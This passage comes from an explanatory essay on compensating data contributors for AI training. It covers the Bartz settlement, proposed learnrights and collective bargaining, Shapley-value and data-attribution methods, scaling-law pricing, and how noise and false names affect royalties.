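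How the money is divided among books has just as little to do with contribution. Every title gets the same amount, whether it is a picture book or a long history of Europe. To qualify, a book needed a standard identifying number and had to be registered with the U.S. Copyright Office by certain deadlines, because an owner who registers too late cannot claim statutory damages. So one book could receive about $3,000 while an equally useful book in the same pirated library receives nothing. The publisher Macmillan has offered to compensate authors who missed out because it failed to register their books.

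The payment per work also depended on how many other people filed claims. According to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update*, owners had claimed only 264,809 works shortly before the deadline, and the payment would have been about $4,876 per work if no more claims had come in.

None of this makes the settlement bad for the authors. It compensates them for past copying, and they remain free to sue over later conduct and over anything the models produce. Some members of the class asked for a licensing scheme or for credit in Claude's answers, and Martínez-Olguín replied that such requests went beyond the case. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025), expects plaintiffs in similar cases to use $3,000 a work as a starting point, although the figure does not bind other courts. But the case provides no basis for treating $3,000 as the price of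 training on a lawfully bought book, since Alsup had held that such training needed no permission.

### A right to control learning

Creating a new right is one way to change the disagreement point. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, the management scholar Thomas Malone and their co-author Andrew Ting have proposed a "learnright", which would let the owner of a work decide whether companies may use it to train AI, and at what price. People could still read and learn from the work as they do now. Courts would no longer have to decide whether training makes a copy or whether the copy is fair use.

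In the example, a learnright moves the bargain from the third row of the last table to the first and raises the contributors' payment from 0 to 50. Unlike a levy, it leaves the amount to negotiation. A and B also remain competitors, so if each agency has its own learnright and sells separately, L can still use that competition to pay less. With separate even bargains, the contributors get 20 instead of 50. Most of the learnright's value would go to owners of material that a developer can't get elsewhere, unless the other owners could organise.

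### The case for bargaining together

People who argue that data contributors should organise often start by comparing providing data to work. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, suggested in 2013 that internet companies should pay people for what they post. He and several economists, including Glen Weyl, later proposed that society treat data as labour and that people form data unions.

The comparison between users and workers rests more on bargaining position than on effort, though it can seem strained because typing a search query takes almost no effort and nobody thinks of it as a job. A large employer can usually manage without any one worker, while the worker needs the wage. Similarly, a platform can manage without any one user's data, while the user has few other places to go. Employers also gain open-ended authority over their staff, and platforms gain open-ended permission to reuse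 data for purposes nobody had thought of when the user agreed. Labour law responds to this imbalance by letting workers organise. On this view, giving everyone individual ownership of their data would achieve little, because people would sign it away in the terms of service as they do now.

A strike gives data contributors less leverage than it gives factory workers, because a factory stops without its workers but a trained model keeps what it has learned. Contributors can withhold new work, which matters for news and for later models. To withdraw old work, they would need a legal right to have it deleted and a ban on using models trained on it.

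*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, by Nicholas Vincent, Matthew Prewitt and Hanlin Li, extends the argument to journalists, researchers and artists. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition among sellers pushes its price towards zero, however useful it is. The paper proposes that each industry form joint ventures to pool its material and have trusted representatives negotiate terms for its use. The ventures would also have to stop developers from getting the same material another way.

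They considered leaving the matter to regulators, but they expect AI companies to have too much political influence and governments to struggle to coordinate across borders. They also want researchers to improve methods for valuing data, so that contributors can tell whether an offer is good. This would help when a developer understates the total.

### Permission to combine

In most countries, competitors who agree on a price are breaking the law. When A and B unite, they gain the extra 10 entirely because they stop competing with each other, which is the kind of gain antitrust law is meant to prevent. Vincent, Prewitt and Li consider antitrust law perhaps the most basic obstacle, because people may not organise if they fear prosecution. They ask competition authorities to publish guidance or rules declaring such ventures lawful.

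RadicalxChange, where Prewitt works, describes a narrow exception of this kind, called a safe harbour. Groups of rightsholders that met certain conditions could form joint bodies and negotiate with large developers in good faith, with binding arbitration if the talks stalled. Congress would not have to set a price or settle the dispute over fair use. One precedent is the Capper-Volstead Act of 1922, which lets American farmers market their crops through cooperatives, and similar exceptions cover fishing, forestry and labour. A bill to let news publishers bargain jointly with large platforms repeatedly passed the Senate Judiciary Committee but never reached a full Senate vote. The Trump administration's legislative framework for AI now urges Congress to let rightsholders negotiate together.

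The economic case is that a few large developers already face millions of sellers, so keeping the sellers apart protects the buyers' power more than it protects competition. The example fits, since L is the only buyer. The case is weaker where many developers compete for the same material, and a united body could charge small developers prices that only the largest can afford. Vincent, Prewitt and Li acknowledge in a footnote that collective action could produce "labor cartel" conditions, which would also be unhealthy for markets.

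An exception seems least worrying for a body that unites complementary works, because merging them removes vetoes and makes a deal easier to reach. Uniting substitutes raises the price. Competition authorities treat patent pools similarly, usually accepting those that combine complementary patents and distrusting those that combine rival ones. But illustrators and news agencies, whom a safe harbour is supposed to help, are mostly substitutes, so some outside check on the price seems necessary. The American songwriters' societies ASCAP and BMI offer a model. Under long-standing antitrust decrees, a federal judge sets the fee when they can't agree with a customer.

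### A 2021 memo at Anthropic

At least one developer considered paying contributors before the lawsuits began. In the summer of 2021, Anthropic's leaders circulated a memo called "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers", which later became public as an exhibit in *Bartz*. According to RadicalxChange, it proposed that people whose data trained a model should receive a fraction of its profits. They would hold shares in the model in proportion to what they had contributed. Companies would grant these shares voluntarily at first, and the practice would become a norm and then a legal right. Otherwise, the memo predicted, AI companies would grow unpopular while continuing to take data, creators would try to restrict access to their work, and governments would crack down.

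RadicalxChange has given two accounts of who wrote the memo. *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity*, a March 2026 announcement, attributes the framework to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The later essay says that the author is unknown and that margin notes show Amodei, his co-founder Chris Olah and the researcher Andy Jones took the idea seriously. The announcement may have treated Amodei's margin notes as part of the memo, but the authorship is unsettled. Amodei wrote in his notes that the industry might eventually reach such an arrangement, though only after "a bunch of hatred, threats, and mutual acrimony", and that he hoped to avoid this conflict by proposing the arrangement at the start.

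According to RadicalxChange, no AI company has built the scheme or proposed it in public. The usual explanation is that a developer that gave away a share of its profits would have less to spend than rivals who trained on the same material for free. Without a deal, each company could use the data and pay nothing (its "disagreement point" in bargaining terms), so the contributors had no surplus to bargain over. A law that applied to all developers would remove the competitive disadvantage, which is why advocates of the memo's idea also want the safe harbour.

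The memo combined two of the rules. Contributors would split their money in proportion to what each put in, but the fraction of the value they received as a group had to be set another way, such as by a bargain between the two sides.

### Rewarding the power to block

Equal splitting pays people for their power to block a deal. Suppose C assembled its archive in an afternoon, while L spent years on its model. C still gets half of the 40 if L can't get the code elsewhere. A and B, whose reports the model uses every day, get nothing from separate bargains because neither can stop L from using the other's reports. A party can also be paid because it happens to have a legal veto, as with the publishers who filed a form on time for their books.

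Philosophers had this argument before AI models existed. In 1955 R. B. Braithwaite used game theory to divide the evenings between two neighbours, a pianist and a trumpeter, who disturbed each other by playing at the same time. His solution, which differed from Nash's, gave the trumpeter 27 evenings for every 16 of the pianist's, because the trumpeter minded less if both played at once and so had the stronger threat. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* that dividing according to people's power to threaten is not a principle of justice.

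A defender can answer that the argument from necessity does not depend on threats. L and C would be equally indispensable to the 40 even if neither ever considered refusing, and equal shares reflect that. This is a good reply when both parties are necessary because of how the model works, but it is less convincing when the necessity comes from ownership. A and B together are indispensable to the 60, but they count as one necessary party if they merge and as two replaceable ones if they don't, even though their reports are the same in both cases.

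Rawls also objected that Braithwaite had no morally acceptable account of what the neighbours were entitled to before they bargained. A legislature deciding whether developers should need permission to train faces the same problem. It can't take the disagreement point from existing law, because that law is what it is trying to decide. An even split gives the contributors 50 if the legislature starts from a world in which nobody may use a work without consent, but nothing if it starts from one in which anyone may learn from published work.

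## Can contributions to a large model be measured well enough to pay on?

Contributors can negotiate a total payment without measuring what each of them added, but dividing it by contribution requires measurement. The exact calculation is impossible for any real model, so researchers have developed estimates that take less computation. Some of these now run quickly on large models, but paying people requires more accuracy than most other uses of them.

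### The number of models in a full calculation

Calculating the Shapley value requires v(S) for every group S of contributors. Each contributor is either in a group or out of it, so n contributors form 2ⁿ groups, and the developer would have to train a separate model for each.

| Contributors | Models to train |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8 |
| 20 | about 1 million |
| 50 | about 1,000 trillion |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ |

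Researchers can instead average over a random sample of orders. But a single order of a million authors still requires a million models, and halving the error takes four times as many orders. In the running example, agency A adds 60 in one order out of six and nothing in the others. After 100 random orders, the estimate of A's average contribution, which is 10, would typically be wrong by about 2.

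Another way to save money is to experiment on a small model. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) measures how a small proxy model changes when one data source is left out, then extrapolates to the large model with a scaling law. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that predicts how performance improves with more data or weights. The paper acknowledges that results from the proxy may not carry over to a model of a different size or design. This is a serious limitation for payment, because a source that is too difficult for a small model to learn from could be very useful to a large one.

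### Adding up credit during one training run

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) presents In-Run Data Shapley, a method that tracks each example's effect while the developer trains the model once, so it requires no retraining.

At each training step, the program takes a batch of examples and applies the sum of the changes that they would make to the weights. In-Run Data Shapley treats the step as a small game in which the examples are the players. The value of a group of examples is how much the step would reduce the model's error on a separate set of validation texts if only that group changed the weights. Since one step moves the weights very little, a straight-line approximation gives each example's credit:

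credit of example i ≈ η × (gᵢ · g_val)

Here η is the size of the step, gᵢ is the gradient of the error on the example, and g_val is the gradient of the error on the validation texts, as in influence functions. Suppose a model had only two weights, with η = 0.01 and g_val = (2, 1). An example with gradient (3, 0) would score 0.01 × 6 = 0.06. One with gradient (−1, 1) would score −0.01, because it moves the weights in a direction that increases the validation error.

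Under this approximation the examples in a batch don't affect each other's credit, so there is no need to average over orders. A more precise version includes their interactions:

credit of example i ≈ η × (gᵢ · g_val) − (η²/2) × (gᵢ · H G)

G is the sum of the gradients in the batch, and H is the curvature of the validation error. If the model learns the same thing from two examples, the second term usually lowers the credit of both, each by half of their overlap. The method then adds up each example's credits over all the steps, which Shapley's additivity axiom permits.

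Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *dattri-LLM* that the gradient for a single example can contain billions of numbers. But each layer's gradient is built from much smaller sets of numbers, and combining these directly gives the same product gᵢ · g_val without writing out the full gradient. Wang, Mittal and colleagues report that, with this shortcut, the version of their method that needs the least computation adds negligible time to ordinary training.

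They tested it by training GPT-2, a small early language model, on about 160 million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. About 16% of the texts had negative credit in the more precise version. When they removed those texts and retrained, the model needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test error. The scores therefore help identify which texts to leave out, though the experiment doesn't check the amount credited to any particular text.

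Another experiment used GPT-4 to rewrite a training text to various degrees, with the rewritten versions serving as validation texts. The original ranked very high among about 320,000 training texts, even when the new text shared only its topic. The researchers conclude that a work can contribute without being memorised, and that owners should get a royalty share even for outputs that look nothing like their work. The ranking supports the claim about memorisation, but it can't show how large the royalty should be, because even the top-ranked text might account for a tiny fraction of the total contribution.

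The credits also change during training. For a passage of mathematics, general web pages received positive credit early on, when the model was presumably learning basic English. Their credit soon turned negative and then approached zero.

In-Run scores apply to a single training run. If A's report of an election happens to come before B's in L's run, A will probably earn more for it, and a different shuffle could reverse this. Such differences largely average out over thousands of articles, but not for somebody who wrote one essay. Wang, Mittal and colleagues see an advantage in scores that describe a specific model, since that is the model the company sells. But the scores don't show what the model would have been like without A. Every later step starts from weights that A's reports helped to shape, and the scores don't account for how those steps would have gone without them.

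The method can't determine the size of the contributors' pool either. Its credits add up to roughly the whole improvement in the model, so they leave nothing for L's engineers and computers. They also don't give a price for new data. Matlin and colleagues warn that the examples that have most influenced a model so far need not be the best ones to train it on next.

### Pricing from the data mixture and scaling laws

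*How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need* (Weyl and Castro Fernandez, 2026) accepts that existing valuation methods are impractical and proposes calculating prices from two things developers already produce whenever they train a model. The first is the data mixture, the proportions in which the developer combines different kinds of data. If the mixture gives journalism more weight than social media comments, the weights measure how much more valuable journalism is. The second is the developer's scaling laws, which the paper uses to infer what share of the model's value comes from data. According to RadicalxChange, the aim is a workable division among kinds of contributors, without an exact price for every item.

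Standard economics suggests why a training mixture might reveal the value of each kind of data in it. Suppose L has a fixed budget of training tokens and chooses the mixture that produces the best model. If one more token of news would help more than one more token of code, L would swap some code for news. At the best mixture, the last token of each kind must therefore add the same amount. Paying that amount for every token makes the total payment for each kind proportional to its weight in the mixture.

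For the total, *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* converts a scaling law into a value function:

v(D) = c − b × D^(−β)

D is the amount of data, c is the value the model would approach with unlimited data, and b and β are constants. If each unit of data is paid for at its marginal product, the textbook rule for wages, the total payment is β × b × D^(−β). The figures below use this rule to illustrate the principle and are not Weyl and Castro Fernandez's own.

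Let D = 1 be L's present training set, with c = 150, b = 50 and β = 0.3. The model is worth 150 − 50 = 100, and data earns 0.3 × 50 = 15. In training, L's program reads 1 billion tokens of news four times and 6 billion tokens of code once, so news makes up 40% of the 10-billion-token mixture and code makes up 60%. The news therefore earns 6 and the code earns 9, which means a token of news earns four times as much as a token of code. If A and B supplied all the news, and A supplied twice as much as B, A gets 4 and B gets 2. The contributors' total of 15 is far below the 40 they get under the Shapley value, which also credits data for what it adds to much smaller collections.

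This takes very little compute, but the answer depends heavily on c. The next table keeps the model's present value at 100 and β at 0.3.

| Value with unlimited data (c) | b | Payment for all data |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 | 3 |
| 150 | 50 | 15 |
| 200 | 100 | 30 |

Scaling laws predict a model's error, but nobody knows what customers would pay for a model with the lowest possible error, so the calculation needs an estimate of c in dollars from another source. Under this rule, if contributors supplied twice as much data, their combined payment would fall from 15 to about 12, even though the model's value would rise from 100 to about 109, because each extra token would add less.

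*How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* notes that such simple scaling laws count only the amount of data and treat all samples alike. Versions that divide data into clusters still assume diminishing returns throughout, which rules out complements. Yet Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, say that studies repeatedly find interactions between data from different fields. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes one type of formula in which the mixture affects only the lowest error a model could reach, and another in which it also affects how fast the error falls as data grows. If the second type is right, the total for data depends on the mixture, so one can't calculate the total first and divide it afterwards.

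The mixture is also an imperfect record of value. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) defines the best mixture as the one with the lowest error on a chosen target, such as mostly programming questions, for a given model size and number of training tokens, so a developer with different customers would choose different weights. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) finds that the best weight for a scarce kind of text also depends on how much of it exists, and that formulas that ignore repetition fail when a model trains on the same text many times. A low weight can therefore mean that the data is poor or that it is excellent but scarce.

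The biggest problem is that the developer chooses the mixture. Near the best mixture, swapping a little of one kind of data for another hardly affects the model, because the last tokens of each kind are about equally useful. The developer could train L on the news three times instead of four and fill the gap with free text. This would cut the news agencies' payment from 6 to 4.5, possibly with very little harm to the model. Mixtures are informative today partly because nobody is paid according to them. An auditor could run independent experiments to find the best mixture, but that would wipe out much of the cost saving.

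### How accurate attribution is now

The legal scholar Matthew Sag argues that there is no reliable way to trace which works influenced a model's output, so a collecting society for language models would operate more like a tax than like existing collective licences. Tests on small image models suggest that the claim about tracing is too broad, but it seems about right for paying individual authors whose work trained a large language model.

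Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, trained image models on three public collections and used several methods to identify the training pictures that most influenced each generated picture. For each generated picture, they removed the 2% of training pictures ranked most influential, retrained the model from scratch, and generated the picture again from the same random starting point. If a method works well, the new picture should differ more from the original than it would after removing the same number at random. A score of 0.5 means the method did no better than random removal, and 1 means perfect separation between the two.

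| Method | Small photographs | Paintings | Captioned photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual similarity (CLIP) | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| D-TRAK (gradients) | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| MUCS (unlearning) | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| TID (their method) | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| TIDE (their fast version) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

TIDE takes milliseconds for each picture, less time than the model needs to generate it. The results for paintings are impressive, but for captioned photographs the best method is only moderately better than looking for similar pictures, which requires no access to the model.

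These scores test whether a method can find a group of pictures that matters, but a royalty also depends on how much each picture matters. The new methods discard some of that information. TID ignores the size of each gradient because including it made the rankings about 6% worse, and TIDE is trained to reproduce only the order of TID's scores. A method can accurately identify the ten most influential painters and still give no basis for paying the first twice as much as the second.

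Results for language models vary widely. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), researchers planted examples in the training data of an 8-billion-weight Llama model to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, then tested whether attribution methods could find those examples. Random guessing scored 0.105. A method that compares gradients did better or worse than guessing depending on how influence was defined. It scored 0.095 for influence on the model's error over its whole response and 0.296 for influence on how strongly the model preferred its answer. Another method, based on the model's internal representations, averaged 0.258, but its score varied by almost that much between training runs.

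*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) gives a more encouraging result. Its method creates two versions of a model, one slightly more likely to produce a given output and one slightly less likely, then checks which training texts they predict differently. The estimates agreed strongly with the results of retraining from scratch. But *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) explains that retraining is an imperfect standard because randomness in training affects the retrained models. A method can therefore match them closely without being better at finding the relevant texts.

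Methods have become faster, but this has mostly increased the size of model they can handle. Liu, Zhou and colleagues ran several methods on a model with 110 billion weights using four graphics processors. Each run covered 512 passages of 512 tokens, or about 260,000 tokens. A training set of 15 trillion tokens is about 57 million times larger.

Someone in a dispute over payment could try several attribution methods and present the most favourable result, as they could with the settings for a Shapley value. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) raises this danger in its ethics statement. A contract would therefore have to name the method as well as the settings.

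### What noise does to a royalty

*GenAI Systems Should Implement Contribution-Aware Revenue Sharing for Data Providers* (Zhang, 2026), a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that providers should be paid according to their data's measured influence on each output. If a provider's data has a 20% influence on an answer that earns $10, the provider gets $2. Unlike a one-time fee, this would let contributors share in a model's success. But if the providers' influences add up to 100%, they receive the entire $10 and the developer gets nothing, so the proposal still needs a rule for how much of the revenue goes to contributors in total. Zhang also calls for research into faster ways to estimate influence and methods that cover every stage of training.

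Liu, Serrà and colleagues are more cautious about their own method, writing that "attribution scores alone do not establish copying or entitlement to compensation". They advise using the scores alongside independent evidence and context. Even an accurate score would show only that a painting affected an output, not whether the painter had consented, had already been paid, or had any legal claim.

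Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, work out how payments to musicians should change when the scores are inaccurate. In their model, each creator receives a fixed fee plus a royalty on the revenue that the scores attribute to the creator's whole catalogue. Creators dislike uncertain income, and a noisy score makes a royalty more uncertain without tying it any closer to what they contributed. The recommended royalty rate is:

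ρ = I/α, limited to between 0 and 1

The variable I measures how well the scores track the true contribution, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measure, and α measures how strongly the creator dislikes risk. If the noise is random and unrelated to the contribution, I equals SNR/(1 + SNR), where SNR is the ratio of real variation in contributions to noise. Suppose the scores attribute $1,000 of revenue to a catalogue and α is 2.

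| Quality of the scores | I | Royalty rate | Royalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 50% | $500 |
| As much signal as noise | 0.5 | 25% | $250 |
| SNR of 0.05 | 0.048 | 2.4% | $24 |

The formula assumes that linking pay to contribution is worthwhile in itself. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues prove that a company interested only in profit would offer no royalty, because it would have to compensate creators for the extra risk.

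To see how noisy real scores are, they fine-tuned a music generator on 22 artists' catalogues, then trained 22 more versions, each without one of the catalogues. They used 200 generated pieces to compare the scores from two attribution methods with the measured effects of removal. The median catalogue had an SNR of about 0.05, as in the last row of the table. At most one catalogue, a set of 31 classical tracks, had scores accurate enough for a royalty to do better than a fixed fee, and with α at 2 none did. The two methods ranked creators about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of about 1,000. Some catalogues' scores moved in the opposite direction to their true contribution. In a second test, on the melodies and harmonies of 100 artists, no catalogue had scores accurate enough to favour a royalty.

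The researchers estimate that the signal-to-noise ratio would have to be 25 to 40 times higher to capture half the possible benefit of accurate scores. These are small fine-tuning experiments, and larger catalogues might give clearer results. Still, the researchers needed to retrain only one model per catalogue to measure its actual contribution, and the fast methods failed to reproduce those measurements.

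Zhang, Jiang and colleagues say that creators and companies both gain from better measurement, and that the largest gains come from creators whose contributions are hardest to measure now. But the gain to creators depends on competition. In their model, a single company sets the fixed fee just high enough for the creator to accept, so the creator is no better off than without a deal. As generated music takes over more of the market, creators would earn less without a deal, so the fee can fall. Such a fee reflects bargaining power and is a poor measure of contribution. With several companies, one that trails in accuracy earns nothing from an improvement until it overtakes the leader, so it will tend to invest too little.

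Better measurement could also harm contributors if only developers have it. He, Yang and Zhao (2026) point out that a developer can test a dataset by training on it, while its owner has only a rough idea of its quality. In their economic model, developers offer the same price for data of different quality and pick the datasets that are worth more than they cost. Owners therefore also need access to the results. But they shouldn't calculate the scores themselves, because Zhang, Jiang and colleagues show that a creator would profit from reporting scores that look steadier than they are. An auditor or collecting society could calculate the scores for both sides.

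### Works, authors, catalogues and kinds of data

The larger the group of works, the easier its effect is to measure. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) observes that the Shapley value of a single data point typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of the dataset. The random variation between training runs does not shrink in the same way. Suppose removing one work changes a model's performance by a thousandth of the typical difference between two otherwise identical runs, and that the effects of similar works add up. The table shows how many models one would have to train with the group, and how many without it, for the group's effect to be twice its standard error.

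| Works in the group | Effect compared with random variation | Models with, and again without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 8 million |
| 100 | 0.1 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 |

Detecting the effect of a group ten times larger takes a hundredth as many models. Estimating the size of an effect to within 10% would take about 100 times as many models as the table shows, wherever it shows more than one. Direct measurement therefore can't support payments for single works, or for most authors, who have written a few books or a few hundred posts. It could work for a large catalogue, and it works best for a whole kind of data, such as news or code. Mixture experiments work at that level, and the Shapley royalty method also ranked broad sources of text sensibly.

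Existing contracts mostly use flat rates below that level. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list prices of €0.30 to €2 a track for independent music, an equal split between HarperCollins and its authors, and a 25% share of revenue for journalists at *Le Monde*, which their union won through its bargaining power. None of these requires tracing an output to a song or article.

A pool could combine the two approaches by running removal experiments every year or so to divide its money among kinds of data, then dividing each kind's share by a simple key, such as verified works or readership. The people who define the kinds would have considerable influence over the payments. Medical papers, for example, might earn much more as a separate kind than as part of "science". The experiments would still need an agreed measure of performance.

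Flat rates within a kind also have a drawback. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues find that when everyone gets the same contract, creators with distinctive styles tend to leave first because they have better alternatives, and that losing several of them does more harm than the separate losses added together. A pool could let the owner of a large catalogue request a separate removal test and be paid on the result. But the owners who could afford the test would mostly be publishers and record labels, so a distinctive writer with three books would still receive the flat rate.

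## Should replaceable contributors be paid less?

Everyone in the example agrees that the news adds 60 and that either A or B could supply it alone. The dispute is over how much a contributor should lose because someone else could have done the same job, so better measurement would not settle what L owes the two news agencies. The stakes rise quickly with the number of people who could have done the job.

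Suppose k agencies could each supply the same news. Under the Shapley value, an agency earns credit only if it arrives after L and before every other agency. L must therefore come first among these k + 1 parties and that agency second, which happens in 1/(k(k + 1)) of the orders. Each agency gets that fraction of the news's value, and together they get 1/(k + 1). A single body representing all of them would get 1/2 in an even bargain with L, however many members it had. The table applies these formulas to news worth $60 million.

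| Agencies (k) | Each, leave-one-out | Each, Shapley | All, Shapley | All, as one body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 million | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| 2 | 0 | $10 million | $20 million | $30 million |
| 10 | 0 | $545,000 | $5.5 million | $30 million |
| 1,000 | 0 | $60 | $60,000 | $30 million |

With two agencies, the Shapley value seems more generous than leave-one-out payment, but with 1,000 the two rules pay nearly the same. If those 1,000 agencies unite into one body, it gets 500 times what the Shapley value would pay them separately.

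### Divisions that nobody would leave

The core is the set of divisions that no group of parties could improve on by leaving and working on their own. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) shows that no division in the core gives anyone more than their leave-one-out value. If B received more than the total would fall without it, the others would have more to share if they dropped B.

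In the example, A and B therefore get nothing. L and A could make 60 on their own, so L must get at least 60, which leaves C with anything from 0 to 40. Separate even bargains, which give L 80 and C 20, fall in the middle of this range. The Shapley division falls outside it, because L, A and C get only 90 in total but could make 100 without B.

The core restricts payments only where somebody has an alternative. If all four parties were necessary, every division of the 100 would be in the core, including one that gave C everything. Because it depends on alternatives, the core is useful for predicting which voluntary deals will last, and it explains why the pool of 50 tends to break up. But a prediction that A and B would be forced down to zero is not by itself a reason to think they should get zero.

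### What a second copy is worth

The best reason for paying replaceable contributors less is that pay influences what people choose to produce. If 1,000 agencies cover the same press conferences and nobody covers the local courts, paying well for every press conference report will attract yet another agency to the press conferences. Paying for what each report adds would encourage that agency to cover the courts instead. Paying for redundant data also wastes money that L could spend on data its model lacks, such as code.

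*A Marketplace for Data* (2018) proposes a market that builds this principle into the payments. It multiplies each seller's Shapley value by e^(−λs), where s is the total similarity between that seller's data and everyone else's, and λ sets the severity of the penalty. This gives sellers a reason to offer data nobody else has. However, the payments no longer add up to the full value. With λ at 1, two sellers of identical data get 18% each instead of 50%, and the remaining 63% goes to neither.

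These arguments are strongest before L buys anything, when a low price can still change what people produce and what L collects. They are weaker once L has trained on both agencies' reports, because paying B nothing then saves no resources and only affects who keeps the 60. Paying both agencies nothing also wrongly implies that news is worthless to L, when the first source of it is worth 60. Paying 60 to the first agency and nothing to the second would reflect those values accurately, but A and B are in identical positions, so neither is the first.

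### Two fires and one house

A and B are each replaceable only because the other is there. Anyone who denies A payment for this reason must also deny it to B, which leaves 60 of the model's value credited to no one.

Leave-one-out payment has the same problem as the but-for test in law. Courts normally use this test to ask whether the damage would have happened without the defendant's act. If two people start separate fires, each large enough to destroy a house, and the fires merge and burn it down, the test clears them both, because either fire alone would have done the same damage. Such an outcome is overdetermined, meaning that it has more than one sufficient cause. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, note that applying the but-for test strictly in these cases produces results that violate common sense.

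One replacement is the NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. The first fire and dry timber were enough to burn the house, and the timber alone was not, so the first fire was a cause. By the same reasoning, the second fire was a cause, and so is A, since L and A together are enough to make 60 and L alone is not. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* explains how the test relates to the Shapley value. Both depend on what a person adds in different hypothetical situations. Under the NESS test, a person is a cause if their addition is the whole injury in at least one situation. The Shapley value averages the person's additions over all the situations, so it also gives each cause a share.

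Under the Shapley value, each of the two fire-starters pays 50 for a house worth 100. *Responsibility for Cartel Damages* (Napel and Welter, 2022) applies the same principle to companies that fixed prices together, and holds that two firms should pay the same if their membership in the cartel had identical effects on the harm. The core gives no answer for the fires because no payment meets both of Ferey and Dehez's conditions for an acceptable judgment. Each person must pay at least the damage they would have caused alone, which is 100, and at most the damage they added, which is zero.

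Those conditions work better when one injury follows another. Suppose a driver causes damage of 60 and a careless surgeon then adds 40. The driver should pay between 60 and 100, and the surgeon between 0 and 40, the same ranges as for L and C. Under the Shapley value, the driver pays 80 and the surgeon 20. Judges can instead weight the shares by fault, as Dehez and Ferey (2013) proposed in *How to share joint liability*. If the surgeon bore three quarters of the blame for the additional 40, the surgeon would pay 30 and the driver 70.

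The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which two people shoot a third at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him. He argued that the two together harm the victim, even though neither act made a difference on its own. To exclude bystanders, he counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, and he applied the same rule to benefits. In the news example, that group is A and B, and a third party who supplied random characters would not belong to it.

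These comparisons are a good answer to the claim that A and B contributed nothing, but they are less useful for setting a payment. Liability has to cover the whole loss because an innocent person would otherwise bear it, whereas nobody suffers such a loss if L keeps the 60. People also owe nothing for many benefits they receive, such as the view of a neighbour's garden. And the fire-starters split the full 100, with nothing set aside for the timber. The closest equivalent in the example is to treat L as already present, which gives A and B 30 each, three times what they get when L counts as a party.

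### Copies under a second name

Paying replaceable contributors something creates a practical problem, because a contributor can create its own replacement. Suppose one of k interchangeable agencies registers a copy of its reports under a second name. There now appear to be k + 1 agencies, and the copier collects two payments of 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)), which total 2k/(k + 2) times its original payment.

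| Agencies before copying | Change in copier's pay | Change in each other agency's pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −33% | – |
| 2 | 0 | −50% |
| 3 | +20% | −40% |
| 10 | +67% | −17% |
| 1,000 | +99.6% | −0.2% |

Copying is therefore profitable when k is above 2. In the running example, A would gain nothing by copying, but B's payment would fall from 10 to 5, and L would receive the other 5. With ten agencies, the nine honest ones together lose about $818,000, of which the copier gets $364,000 and L gets $455,000. A developer thus profits from duplicates it did not help make, which is a reason to let someone else run the register of contributors.

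Copying is more attractive still when the contributors divide a pot of fixed size. In an example from *A Marketplace for Data*, two sellers of identical data start with half each, and one copy raises the copier's share to two thirds. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, prove that copying never lowers a party's Shapley payment as long as data has diminishing returns. (This condition fails when L is a party, since A's reports are worth nothing before L arrives and 60 afterwards. That is why a lone agency loses by copying.)

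In one of their examples, a party adds 3 if it joins first, 2 on average if it joins second, and 1 if it joins last. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 2. If the party adds a copy of itself, it takes two places in the joining order and earns credit at the earlier one. The weights on 3, 2 and 1 shift from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which raises its total payment to 2.33. Under the Banzhaf value, which weights all groups equally, one copy leaves the total at 2 and further copies reduce it.

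Under leave-one-out payment, C would lose its entire payment of 40 if it registered its archive twice, because neither copy would be necessary. The same would happen if a stranger registered a copy, so a rule that discourages owners from copying their own data can leave them exposed to copying by others. The similarity penalty in *A Marketplace for Data* has a milder form of this weakness. If one of two sellers with identical data makes a copy, its own payment falls from 18% of the value to 9%, but its rival's falls from 18% to 4.5%. A seller with enough money could use this to drive a competitor out.

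### Attempts to stop false names

Burnat and Davidson (2026) prove in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* that no rule can both pay exact Shapley values to every registered name and make false names unprofitable in all cases. Their proof uses a split rather than a copy, like the division of C's archive into two interdependent halves.

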